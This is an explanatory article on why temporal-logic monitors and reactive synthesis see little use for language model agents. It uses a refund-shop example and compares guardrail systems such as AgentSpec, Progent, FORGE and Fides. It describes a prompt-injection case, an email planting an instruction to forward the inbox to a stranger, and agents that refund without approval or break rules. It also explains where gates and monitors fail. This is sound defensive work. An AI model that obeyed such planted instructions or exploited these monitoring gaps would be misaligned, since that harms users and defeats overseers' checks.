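# Why temporal-logic specification and synthesis have seen little use for language model agents

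## What are temporal specifications, monitors and synthesis?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events. A rule like "no refund before approval" becomes a short formula with an exact meaning that software can process. A monitor is a program that reads the record of a system's behaviour step by step and reports whether the formula holds. A synthesis tool uses the formula to construct a controller that obeys it whatever the surroundings do. Hardware designers and robotics researchers have used these methods for decades. Programs in which a language model chooses the actions mostly rely on written instructions, simpler rules or the judgement of a second model, which are looser. The reason depends a good deal on what the formal methods need as input, as a small example shows.

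### The agent and its trace

An online shop might use a language model to handle customer service. The model can use four software functions, called tools, which look up an order, request a supervisor's approval for a refund, issue the refund, and email the customer a confirmation. A surrounding program sends the model a prompt containing the shop's instructions, a description of the tools and the conversation so far. The model answers with text for the customer or with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as a refund of $20 on order 1182. The program runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, and this loop continues until the session ends. The model and the program together make up a language model agent.

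Each session leaves a trace, the ordered record of what the agent and its environment did. Whoever builds the monitor has to decide what counts as one step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks tool calls against temporal rules. It counts each agent action as one step and records each tool's result with its call, so "the next step" means the agent's next action. If results counted as separate steps, the same formula would mean something else.

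Temporal formulas refer to atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step. The labelling function determines which ones are true. The shop example needs only four at first: `lookup` (the agent looks up an order), `approved` (a supervisor's approval comes back), `refund` (the agent issues a refund) and `confirmed` (the agent emails a confirmation). The labelling function can determine most of these from the tool's name. Other propositions compare values. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the policy caps refunds at $42 and the agent proposes $50, so the comparison is false and the checker rejects the call before any money moves.

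### From plain rules to formulas

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) is the primary source for temporal logic in computing. It adapted a logic of tenses to the verification of software. Pnueli had in mind programs such as operating systems, which normally do not halt and are correct if they respond properly for as long as the machine runs. He reduced the correctness of programs to two notions, invariance (something holds throughout) and eventuality (whenever one thing happens, another follows sooner or later). Expressing these took only two operators, G for "always" and F for "eventually". The formula `G(p → F q)` means that whenever p holds, q holds at the same time or later, as when an operating system eventually grants every request it receives.

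Researchers later added operators for "next" and "until", and others that refer to the past. The resulting language is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It is called "linear" because a formula is true or false of a single sequence of events, rather than of a branching tree of possible futures.

LTL assumes that the sequence never ends, which suits an operating system but not a customer interaction that ends after a refund. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies a version, usually called LTLf, that keeps the syntax but interprets it over finite traces. Its operators have the following meanings, with the past operator "once" added at the end.

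| Operator | Written | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| next | `X p` | a step i+1 exists and p is true there |
| until | `p U q` | q is true at some step j, with j ≥ i, and p is true at every step from i up to but not including j |
| eventually | `F p` | p is true at step i or at some later step |
| always | `G p` | p is true at step i and at every later step |
| once | `O p` | p is true at step i or at some earlier step |

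A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first step. De Giacomo and Vardi's definition has only two basic temporal operators, "next" and "until". `F p` abbreviates `true U p`, and `G p` abbreviates `¬F ¬p`, "never not p". Ordinary LTL uses the same definitions, except that every step has a next step.

Three of the shop's rules, in English and in symbols:

- "Always, a refund implies that approval occurred earlier": `G(refund → O approved)`
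- "The agent issues no refund until it has looked up an order": `(¬refund) U lookup`
- "A confirmation follows every refund": `G(refund → F confirmed)`

The first two of these three rules have problems that are easy to miss. The lookup rule requires a lookup to happen, because `p U q` is true only if q eventually happens, whereas the English sentence leaves this open. If a customer only asks about opening hours and the agent looks nothing up, the agent breaks the rule even though it has refunded nothing. If the shop does not want that, it has to write `((¬refund) U lookup) ∨ G ¬refund`, which also accepts sessions without any refund.

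The catch in the approval rule concerns data. The proposition `approved` does not record which order the supervisor approved, so one approval for order 1182 covers every later refund in the session, including a refund on order 2044 that no supervisor has seen. To tie the two together one needs either a separate pair of propositions for each order or first-order temporal logic, which can quantify over data: `∀x G(refund(x) → O approved(x))`, for every order x. (Strictly, "once" also includes the present step, so the formula would accept an approval and a refund at the same moment. With one action per step this cannot happen.)

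The "next" operator, `X`, is always false on the last step of a finite trace because no step follows. Suppose the shop requires that after a failed refund the agent's next action is to hand the case to a human, `G(failed → X handover)`. If the refund fails on the last step of the session, `X handover` is false and the session violates the rule. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) therefore also defines "weak next", which is true on the last step whatever formula it is applied to. Rule authors have to choose between the two operators on finite traces, but not in LTL, where every step has a next one.

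The approval rule can also be written without a past operator, as "no refund occurs until approval does, if either ever does". But past operators often make a precondition shorter to state, and they can reduce the computation needed to check it. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that a logic with only past operators can express exactly what LTLf can, and that the machines for checking its formulas take exponentially less computation to construct. Only people who write their rules in the past form from the start get this saving, because translating between the two forms takes a lot of computation.

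None of these operators measures time. Plain LTL cannot express "a confirmation follows within 24 hours" unless the labelling function reads a clock and supplies a proposition such as "24 hours have passed". Pnueli mentioned quantitative requirements of this kind, such as response times in milliseconds, but set them aside.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a rule for which any violation is certain by some finite point in the trace. The approval rule is a safety property because once the agent issues a refund without approval, no later event can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, and no finite prefix of an infinite trace can violate it. The confirmation rule is a liveness property because the email could still go out at the next step, however long the customer has waited. The lookup rule combines the two, since it forbids refunds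 before a lookup and also requires that a lookup takes place.

Finite sessions blur this distinction. If a session ends without a confirmation, its finite record is enough to prove that the confirmation rule was violated. For this reason, De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is not a fully appropriate word for "eventually" on finite traces. The distinction still holds while a session is running, because an observer can detect a refund that breaks the approval rule as soon as it happens, but can establish that a confirmation is missing only when the session ends.

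Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a safety rule, observing the agent live and replaying its completed trace always give the same answer about whether it broke the rule, provided that the environment met the rule's assumptions. Rules that require something to happen sooner or later need an additional check when the session closes. Somebody must then decide when a session has closed, which isn't obvious if the customer has simply stopped replying.

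A few standard formulas also change meaning on finite traces, even though they are written the same way. On an infinite trace, `G F p` means that p holds infinitely often; an engineer might use it to require that a server never stops checking its queue. On a finite trace, it is true exactly when p holds at the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi show that `F G p`, which on infinite traces means that p eventually becomes permanently true, is equivalent to the same condition on finite traces. So a formula copied from a hardware textbook may place a much weaker requirement on a chat session than on a circuit. The confirmation rule keeps its meaning on finite traces because an implication separates its "always" from its "eventually".

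### A monitor run by hand

To check the approval rule a monitor needs to remember only whether an approval has occurred so far. That is a single bit, which it updates at every step:

`once p` is true now if `p` is true now, or if `once p` was true at the previous step.

The bit starts as false. At each event, the monitor updates `once approved` and then checks `refund`. If `refund` is true and the bit is false, the agent has broken the rule. The monitor never rereads the trace, so the computation per event doesn't grow as the trace gets longer.

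A monitor can give three verdicts on an unfinished trace. The verdict is "satisfied" if every way of continuing, including stopping at once, would satisfy the formula. It is "violated" if every way of continuing would violate the formula. Otherwise it is "undecided", and if it is still undecided when the session ends, the monitor evaluates the formula on the complete trace.

The following session has five events, and the agent in it refunds first and asks afterwards.

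| Step | Event | `once approved` | Approval rule | Lookup rule | Confirmation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks for the order number | false | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | Agent looks up order 1182 | false | undecided | satisfied | undecided |
| 3 | Agent refunds $20 | false | violated | satisfied | undecided |
| 4 | Supervisor's approval comes back | true | violated | satisfied | undecided |
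| 5 | Agent emails a confirmation | true | violated | satisfied | undecided |
| End | Session closes | true | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

The approval at step 4 changes the bit but comes too late to change the verdict. If the approval had come before the refund, the verdict on the approval rule would have become "satisfied" as soon as the approval arrived, because `once approved` stays true from then on and no continuation can break the rule. From that point, the monitor would also no longer protect against a refund on the wrong order.

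The confirmation rule stays undecided even after the email at step 5, because the agent could issue another refund and forget to confirm it. It was also undecided after step 3, but then the shop still owed the customer an email. Xiao and colleagues distinguish these two cases by using four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated and, while the rule is undecided, currently satisfied or currently violated.

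Software can produce a monitor from any LTLf formula. One standard method translates the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads events. Three states are enough for the approval rule: no approval yet, approval received, and rule broken. The other method, formula progression, rewrites the formula as events arrive. De Giacomo and colleagues describe it as splitting a formula into a condition to check on the current step and a remainder to check from the next step on. In the session above, the confirmation rule starts as `G(refund → F confirmed)`. After the refund at step 3, the remainder is `F confirmed ∧ G(refund → F confirmed)`, which is the original rule plus a confirmation that is still due. Step 4 leaves this remainder unchanged, and step 5 removes `F confirmed`.

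ContrAgent uses progression, which avoids constructing the full automaton but has a small drawback. The program reports a permanent violation when the remainder simplifies to "false", and Xiao and colleagues note that this can happen some steps after the violation has become certain.

### Synthesis as a game

A monitor checks behaviour that something else produces. Synthesis is more ambitious. In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) argues for it by asking why we should verify a program at all if a tool could construct one that is correct from the start. According to Pnueli, the logician Alonzo Church first posed the problem in 1965, for circuits. Methods from the early 1980s could extract a program from a temporal formula, but the program was reliable only if its environment cooperated.

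In their 1989 paper *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner changed the requirement so that the program must meet its specification in every possible environment, including a hostile one. Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues date the modern approach to this paper in *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*. Synthesis under this requirement is called reactive synthesis, and it is usually pictured as a game between two players.

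The propositions are divided into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the system controls. In the shop, what the customer writes and what the supervisor decides are inputs, while the agent's tool calls are outputs. In every round the environment picks truth values for the inputs and the system picks them for the outputs, and the rounds together form a trace. The system wins if the trace satisfies the formula. A strategy is a function that gives the system's next outputs for any history of inputs, and a winning strategy is one that wins whatever inputs the environment picks. If a winning strategy exists, the specification is realizable, and the strategy is the controller the engineer wanted. With LTLf, the system only has to reach some finite point where the trace so far satisfies the formula, and it may stop there.

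Authors differ on whether the agent or its environment moves first, and the choice can matter. De Giacomo and colleagues have the agent move first, as is customary in planning. The documentation for Spot's synthesis tool *ltlsynt* defines a controller that sees the current input before it responds, which is closer to customer service.

The refund rules show how a reasonable specification can fail. The rule `G(refund → O approved)` is realizable on its own, and the simplest winning strategy is never to refund anybody. The shop did not intend that, so it adds `G(asked → F refund)`, which requires every request for a refund to be followed eventually by one. Now the environment can win if the customer asks and the supervisor never approves. The controller must then either refund without approval, which breaks the first rule, or never refund, which breaks the second. The two rules together are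 therefore unrealizable, although they are satisfiable, since a session with a prompt approval can satisfy both.

One repair is to add an assumption about the environment, for example that approval eventually comes whenever the agent refers a case to the supervisor: `G(referred → F approved)`. The system then has to keep its rules only in plays where the assumption holds, so a controller that refers each request, waits for approval, and then pays will win. This guarantees nothing if the supervisor sometimes says no. The other repair is to weaken the requirement to `G(asked → F (refund ∨ declined))`. This is also realizable, but a controller that declines every customer satisfies it. Pnueli had the same difficulty with an arbiter, a textbook device that grants several clients the use of one shared resource. His specification was unrealizable because it did not require clients to return the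 resource.

Other specifications fail because they require knowledge of the future. Kupferman and colleagues give the formula `G(q ↔ X p)`, where the system controls q and the environment controls p. At each step, the system would have to set q according to what the environment does at the next step. In the shop example, the agent would have to send an apology exactly one step before each complaint, and at no other time.

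To solve the game for an LTLf formula, a tool first builds the formula's automaton and treats its states as positions in the game. It marks the states in which the formula is satisfied. It then marks every state from which the system has a move that leads to a marked state however the environment responds, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. If the starting state is marked, the specification is realizable, and the strategy consists of the moves that led the tool to mark each state. This search is fast relative to the size of the automaton, but the automaton may be enormous, and in the worst case synthesis time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

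According to Spot's documentation, if any controller exists for an LTL formula, then one with finite memory exists. The synthesized controller can therefore be written as a table that lists the output and the next state for each state and input. Engineers call this a Mealy machine. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bot that handles proposed changes to a program. Its inputs are whether the tests pass and whether a reviewer approves, and its outputs are "proceed" and "hold".

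### Four ways to use a formula

The least demanding use of a monitor is to check a finished log. A program replays the trace through the monitor and reports the final verdict. It needs the log, the labelling function and the formula, and it does not affect the session. In the five-event example, it would find the missing approval but would not recover the $20 from the customer.

Gating puts the same monitor between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, the gate works out which propositions the call would make true and provisionally advances the monitor. If the verdict is "violated", the gate blocks the call and removes the proposed step from the trace. In the example, it would have stopped the refund at step 3. ContrAgent uses one set of compiled rules for both gating and checking logs. A gate is less effective for propositions that depend on a tool's result, since the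 result does not exist until the tool has run. ContrAgent can withhold a bad result from the model, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, that does not undo what the tool did. A gate also cannot perform an action the agent has omitted, such as sending a confirmation, so ContrAgent can only remind the agent that the action is still required.

Shielding requires looking ahead. The shop might tighten its policy so that the action right after a refund must be the confirmation email, and the agent may email a confirmation only if the customer has earlier verified the address by clicking a link. The agent then proposes an approved refund for a customer who has not clicked. A gate allows it, because a monitor reports a violation only when no continuation can satisfy the rule, and the customer might still click in time. If the customer does not, the agent's next action breaks one rule or the other.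 A shield, which a tool synthesises from the game with the click as a move of the environment, forbids the refund until the customer has verified the address. A gate allows an action if some continuation keeps the rules, while a shield allows it only if the agent can keep them whatever the customer does. Published usage is looser. Xiao and colleagues say that ContrAgent can "shield" an agent, although it rejects a call only on a permanent violation and so works as a gate.

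If the whole controller is synthesised, it chooses the tool calls instead of the language model. It determines when to look up, refer, refund and confirm, while the model still handles tasks such as reading the customer's message and wording the reply. The guarantee then covers omissions as well as forbidden acts, as long as the labels are right and the assumptions about the environment hold. However, the specification has to be much more complete. The shop can check a log for unapproved refunds with one line of logic, but to synthesise the agent's decisions, it has to write down everything it wants the agent to do for a customer. Otherwise, it may get a controller that never refunds anybody.

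## How much are they used with language model agents, and what is used instead?

Research on temporal rules for language model agents grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Deployed agents are harder to study because most belong to companies that do not publish how the agents work. Practitioners who have described their agents rely mainly on fixed sequences of steps, short runs and human approval. On this thin evidence, "little use" is a fairly accurate description of deployment, but less so of research.

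### What researchers have built

The most careful count so far comes from Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of work on specifying, verifying and enforcing what agents do. Between 20 and 29 May 2026, they searched six databases for work published since 2022, using eight search strings. One reviewer screened the 71 distinct records and kept 38 studies. They classified each study by its formal basis and by whether the checking happens before the agent acts, while it runs, or afterwards.

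Temporal logic is the most common formal basis, used in 13 of the 38 studies, and 11 of those 13 date from 2025 or 2026. Eight of the 38 studies work at run time. Going by the review's classification table, only three of these eight use temporal logic, including LogicGuard, which supervises an agent in the video game Minecraft. Of the other ten temporal-logic studies, five translate English into formulas and five check a plan or a model of the system before anything runs.

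Thirteen out of 38 is about a third, but this is not an estimate of the share of agent safety research that uses temporal logic, let alone the share of agents. Most of the search strings contained phrases such as "formal verification", "model checking" or "temporal logic", so they favoured papers on formal methods. The 38 do not include well-known agent defences that lack this vocabulary, such as Progent, CaMeL and Fides (all described below). Three of the translation papers do not involve agents.

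The review also missed papers. In September 2026, three of its authors repeated the search and independently screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed well (Fleiss' kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and found ten relevant papers that the original search should have caught. The review does not cover companies' proprietary systems.

Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for the field's nine main claims, using a scale adapted from medicine that rates how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. They graded none "High", two "Moderate" and seven "Very Low", the lowest grade. One of the seven is the claim that enforcing LTL at run time achieves 100% conformance in closed domains. It rests on two studies, and the rule language of one, AgentSpec, has no temporal operators.

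According to the review, run-time monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated production deployment. The production system in its comparison of run-time overheads is Meta's LlamaFirewall, which scans prompts, reasoning and generated code. The reviewers classify LlamaFirewall as mainly heuristic, so its deployment is not evidence for temporal logic.

### What deployed agents rely on

The best source on deployed agents is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use, and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a deployed system. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The language model decides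 only how to complete each task. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox.

Runs are also short. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Teams limited the damage an agent could do in other ways too:

- Some agents can only read data and write reports for engineers.
- Some work through wrapper functions that hide the production system.
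- Some have the same access rights as the user they serve.
- Agents that face customers often need a human's approval at critical steps.

None of this requires a temporal formula. When the program fixes the order of steps, no separate rule is needed to set it, and a run of four steps has little history for a rule to refer to. The interviewed teams also said they currently prioritize quality and correctness over security, and that they got their security from restrictions like these.

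Of 31 respondents in the study, 74% used human review, 52% used a language model as judge and 42% used rule-based checks. These methods were for evaluating an agent's output, not for blocking its actions. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and data collection ended in November 2025. Pan and colleagues advise treating the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of prevalence.

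Companies that control access to cloud services often have a general policy engine already. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, discuss Open Policy Agent, Amazon's Cedar and Google's Zanzibar, and describe their targets as "stateless or weakly-stateful resources". Such an engine decides a request from the requester's identity, group memberships and the attributes of the resource. If so, it can apply the refund shop's approval rule only if the application records the approval itself and passes it in as an attribute. (Palumbo and colleagues offer a competing system, so theirs is not a neutral description.)

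Guardrails made for agents keep a little more history. According to Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, their typical rules inspect the pending call and at most a flag set earlier in the session. At least one product, Invariant Guardrails, goes further. Xiao and colleagues describe it as matching patterns over the trace, such as one call followed by another, though without a formal semantics.

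### What the alternatives can express

The table compares the main alternatives on the refund shop's rules and a few other rules. It describes each in its basic form, since a programmer can extend most of them with custom code.

| Mechanism | What it consults | A rule it can express | A rule it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the pending call | the call's name and arguments | no refund above $42 | no refund before approval |
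| Session flag | one stored bit | no refund before some approval | no refund on any order before approval of that same order |
| Datalog rules | recorded past events | no refund on any order before approval of that same order | a confirmation follows every refund |
| Fixed workflow | the current position in the workflow | look up, get approval, refund and confirm, in that order | no refund before approval, with the agent free to do everything else in any order |
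| Information-flow labels | where data came from and who may see it | no email to an outsider with data from a confidential file | at most three refunds in a session |
| Language model as judge | whatever its prompt contains | the reply does not pressure the customer | any rule that must get the same verdict every time |

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tests an agent's pending call against rules, each consisting of a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. A check is a list of predicates, each possibly negated, that must all hold, and it cannot use the temporal operators "until" or "once".

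But developers write the predicates in ordinary code. A predicate called `approved_earlier` could search the whole session, and the rule would then enforce an order of events. The temporal condition would be inside that function, where tools for analysing the rules cannot inspect it. AgentSpec can also trigger a rule when the agent finishes and respond by invoking an action, so with a suitable predicate it could send a confirmation email that the agent had not sent. A gate that only blocks calls cannot do this.

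Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with code-writing agents, with milliseconds of overhead. A command that deletes files is risky whatever preceded it, so checking each call on its own can catch many unsafe actions.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes history into account by changing its rules during the session. A policy lists the tools the agent may call and the permitted arguments, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. After each tool result, a language model proposes an updated policy, and a solver checks whether it permits anything the old one did not. An update that only narrows the permissions takes effect at once, but one that widens them needs explicit approval.

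In Progent's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email, one of which is to post a summary on Slack. Giving the agent access to Slack widens the policy, so it needs approval. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, the policy is automatically narrowed to allow messages only to that user. A later email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model that updates the policy, permission to send email would widen the policy again, and the approver can refuse it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the output of an agent's tools, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%.

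The shop could use Progent to impose its approval rule by leaving the refund tool out of the initial policy and adding it once the supervisor agrees. But no written rule would require that order. It would depend on which policy changes the updating model generates and which of them the approver accepts.

A **session flag** is the single bit from the hand-run monitor in the previous section, except that a programmer maintains it instead of generating it from a formula. The current state of any LTLf formula's automaton fits in a few bits, so flags and some code can enforce anything that a monitor for plain LTLf can. The formula's advantage must therefore be that it is easier to write, check or reuse.

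**Rules over past events.** FORGE, the system by Palumbo and colleagues, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for database queries. In this notation the shop's rule for individual orders could be:

`Deny(a) :- Refund(a, x), not Approved(x)`

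This Datalog rule denies an action `a` if `a` is a refund on order `x` and the record contains no approval of `x`. It has the same effect as the first-order formula `∀x G(refund(x) → O approved(x))`. The rule needs no "once" operator because everything in the record has already happened.

The graph also lets a rule ignore events that did not affect the action. A formula over a single sequence accepts any earlier approval, even one that a supervisor gave to a different agent working in parallel. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a system in which several agents assess drug side effects. Each agent session needed its own approval before it could query the drug labels of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without enforcement and none with FORGE, and all 15 answers stayed correct.

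On AgentDojo, adding FORGE to an agent that already used a prompting defence lowered the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

Xiao and colleagues point out that a FORGE policy can require that something has already happened but cannot require a follow-up action. Each check returns only "permit" or "deny" for the current action, so an agent can refund a customer and never send the confirmation without violating the policy.

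In a fixed workflow, the program does send the confirmation, because the developers wrote that step into it, but they have to foresee the whole job. If they loosened the workflow to allow every order of steps except a refund before approval, the resulting graph would be the automaton for the temporal formula.

Workflow graphs are also easy to verify in advance. Dantas and colleagues report that the tool AgentProof checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. AgentProof needs the complete graph beforehand, so it can't check agents that plan as they go. Temporal checking is therefore easiest in systems whose developers have already fixed the order of steps by hand.

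**Information-flow tracking** enforces rules about where data came from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, in which every piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

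These labels spread, however. Once a stranger's email enters the model's context, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy forbids consequential actions. To avoid this, Fides stores the email in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. If the task depends on the content, a second model without tools reads the email and answers in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer limits the stranger's influence to one bit, which a policy may allow. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo.

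*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups CaMeL with Fides as systems that keep untrusted data away from the planning model. CaMeL's plan is a program in restricted Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how the system checks each tool call against the origin of its data and the context.

Labels and temporal rules can be combined. A temporal rule can use a label as an atomic proposition, as in `G(send → ¬secret)`. Costa and colleagues note that Fides could also easily keep the sequence of past actions and check rules about it.

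Developers can give a **language model judge** any rule they can write in English, including vague rules that no formula captures. But its verdicts vary from run to run, as Xiao and colleagues point out. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used a judge combined it with human review.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some security requirements cannot be expressed in LTL, however good the logs and labels are. The standard example is non-interference, which requires that secret inputs do not affect what an outsider can observe.

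Suppose an agent reads a medical file and then either emails the patient's employer "meeting confirmed" or sends nothing. The email contains no medical information, but if the agent sends it only when the patient is healthy, the employer can work out who is ill. No single run reveals this leak, so finding it requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done if the file had been different.

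*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes this precise. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce belongs to the set. Every LTL formula defines a trace property. Non-interference is not a trace property, and the medical example shows why. Suppose some LTL formula did express non-interference.

1. An agent that always sends the email leaks nothing, so the formula must accept both of its runs, "ill, email" and "healthy, email".
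2. An agent that never sends it leaks nothing either, so the formula must also accept "ill, no email" and "healthy, no email".
3. The leaking agent produces only "healthy, email" and "ill, no email". The formula accepts both runs, and therefore accepts the leaking agent.

So no such formula exists. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of permitted systems rather than permitted runs. Some more ordinary requirements are also hyperproperties, such as "the mean response time over all sessions is under one second", because one slow session may be acceptable if the others are fast.

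They contrast this with the policy that a system may not write to the network after reading a file, which is a trace property. With one action per step, it can be written as `G(read → G ¬write)`. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) extended LTL to HyperLTL, which can compare runs by quantifying over several at once. But a monitor on a live session has access to only that run, so it cannot observe what would have happened with a different medical file.

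This limit does not fully explain why temporal logic is little used, because Fides does not enforce non-interference either. It enforces a weaker condition called explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from flowing directly into a public channel but does not stop an observer from inferring secrets from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues consider full non-interference too restrictive. In practice, it would forbid nearly every public action after the agent has read anything secret, which is much the same as the file-and-network rule. Their proof assumes that the language model is deterministic. If the same file can lead to different actions by chance, the comparison between two runs needs a more complicated definition.

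### Would a few lines of code do?

There is a simpler explanation for the low use of temporal logic, which is that hardly anyone needs it. Many real policies have the form "A before B", and a programmer can enforce one in two lines:

```
if event is approval of order x:  approved.add(x)
if call is refund on order x and x not in approved:  block
```

This code even handles individual orders, which the plain LTLf version of the rule did not.

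Research on formal methods gives this view some support. The drug-label policy in MALADE is an "A before B" rule, and so is the rule in another of FORGE's case studies, which holds back a coding agent's changes until security scans have covered them. Kekatos and colleagues argue for first-order temporal logic, but their five generic rules all require some approval, consent or confirmation before a risky action. Counting real policies by form would help settle the matter, but neither the practitioner survey nor the systematic review does this.

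Agents need some form of enforcement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested agents with and without symbolic guardrails. Without them, agents broke rules in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark, counting only rules that the guardrails can enforce. With guardrails, agents broke none of these rules, and the study found no sign that they completed fewer tasks. This is a good reason to check rules in software, whether with a temporal-logic formula or with the two lines above.

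Kekatos and colleagues concede that custom code can check a finite history, but object that each application encodes its policies afresh, in code that is hard to audit, reuse or verify. A formula's meaning does not depend on the program around it, and independently written monitors can evaluate it. In one of their tests, three such monitors flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded attacks. Xiao and colleagues similarly keep their rules in a library, separate from any particular model, so that different agents in the same field can share them.

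The other part of the reply concerns conflicts between rules. Suppose three departments of the shop each contribute one:

- A confirmation email follows every refund: `G(refund → F confirmed)`
- A refund closes the case: `G(refund → closed)`
- Once a case is closed, the agent sends no more confirmations: `G(closed → G ¬confirmed)`

Each rule is reasonable, and three separate pieces of code enforcing them could each pass their own tests. Together, the rules make every refund a violation, because the agent must then send an email that it may not send. A simple consistency check would miss this, since a session without refunds satisfies all three. If the shop adds `F refund`, which requires a refund at some point, and uses a tool to check whether any session satisfies all four formulas, the tool will find that none does, before any customer is affected.

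Such checks are also possible without temporal logic. FORGE's Datalog rules can be searched offline for contradictions between "allow" and "deny", and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent comes with an analyser for overlapping conditions. These tools compare rules about whether to permit an action now. The shop's conflict involves something the agent still has to do later, which neither kind of rule expresses directly.

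How useful these methods are depends on the number of rules and how many agents share them. A programmer could find the conflict above by reading three lines, but probably not if the three rules were scattered among two hundred. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had written their own agent software instead of using an outside framework. A team with one such agent and a fixed workflow has little use for a shared library of formulas, and it would have to connect the monitor to its own code before using it.

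## Is synthesis too hard to compute?

Reactive synthesis is too hard to compute in the worst case, because the time it takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For years this kept engineers from using it. But the best tools now solve more than four fifths of the problems in the field's annual competition, and a monitor avoids most of this computation. Computing time therefore explains only part of why synthesis is rarely used for language model agents. Faster solvers would not address the unbounded data in tool calls or the lack of an agreed model of how customers, tools and web pages behave.

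### Where the two exponentials come from

The classical procedure turns the formula into an automaton, the automaton into a game, the game into a winning strategy, and the strategy into a finite-state controller. Building the automaton takes the most computation. Pnueli traces one exponential to translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and the other to making that automaton deterministic. In a nondeterministic automaton, the same event can lead to several next states, and the automaton accepts a trace if at least one of the resulting paths succeeds. Synthesis needs a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each event, because a controller has to act on what has happened so far, before it is known which path will succeed.

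Suppose a shop issues voucher codes of n bits. Later a customer presents a code, and the controller must accept it if and only if the shop has issued it. The formula is short because it needs only one clause per bit to express that the presented code matches an issued one.

A nondeterministic automaton can guess at the start which n-bit code the customer will present, store it, and check the guess when the customer presents a code. That takes roughly one state per possible code, or 2^n states, which is the first exponential. The controller has to handle whichever code comes back, so its automaton must store the set of all codes issued so far. There are 2^(2^n) such sets, which is the second exponential. With 3-bit codes there are 8 codes and 256 sets, and with 6-bit codes there are 64 codes and about 18 billion billion sets.

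Later papers credit *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) with showing that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it in 2^(2^p(n)) steps, where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within such a bound. Some of those problems provably need more than singly exponential time, so no future algorithm for LTL synthesis can be fast on every formula. Pnueli recalled that the result discouraged further research for a long time.

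*Synthesis of Trigger Properties* argues that verification looks much faster than synthesis, but that the comparison is partly misleading. Researchers measure the running time of verification against the size of the specification and the program together, but measure that of synthesis against the size of the specification alone. For some specifications, every correct program is doubly exponentially large, so just reading the program to verify it would take doubly exponential time.

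The voucher controller is such a program if one counts its states, but it is small when written as ordinary software. With 20-bit codes, a record of which codes the shop has issued takes 2^20 bits, or about 131 kilobytes. The two lines of code that block refunds on unapproved orders keep the same kind of record. So synthesis is hard to compute partly because it works with a controller's states instead of writing a program that has memory.

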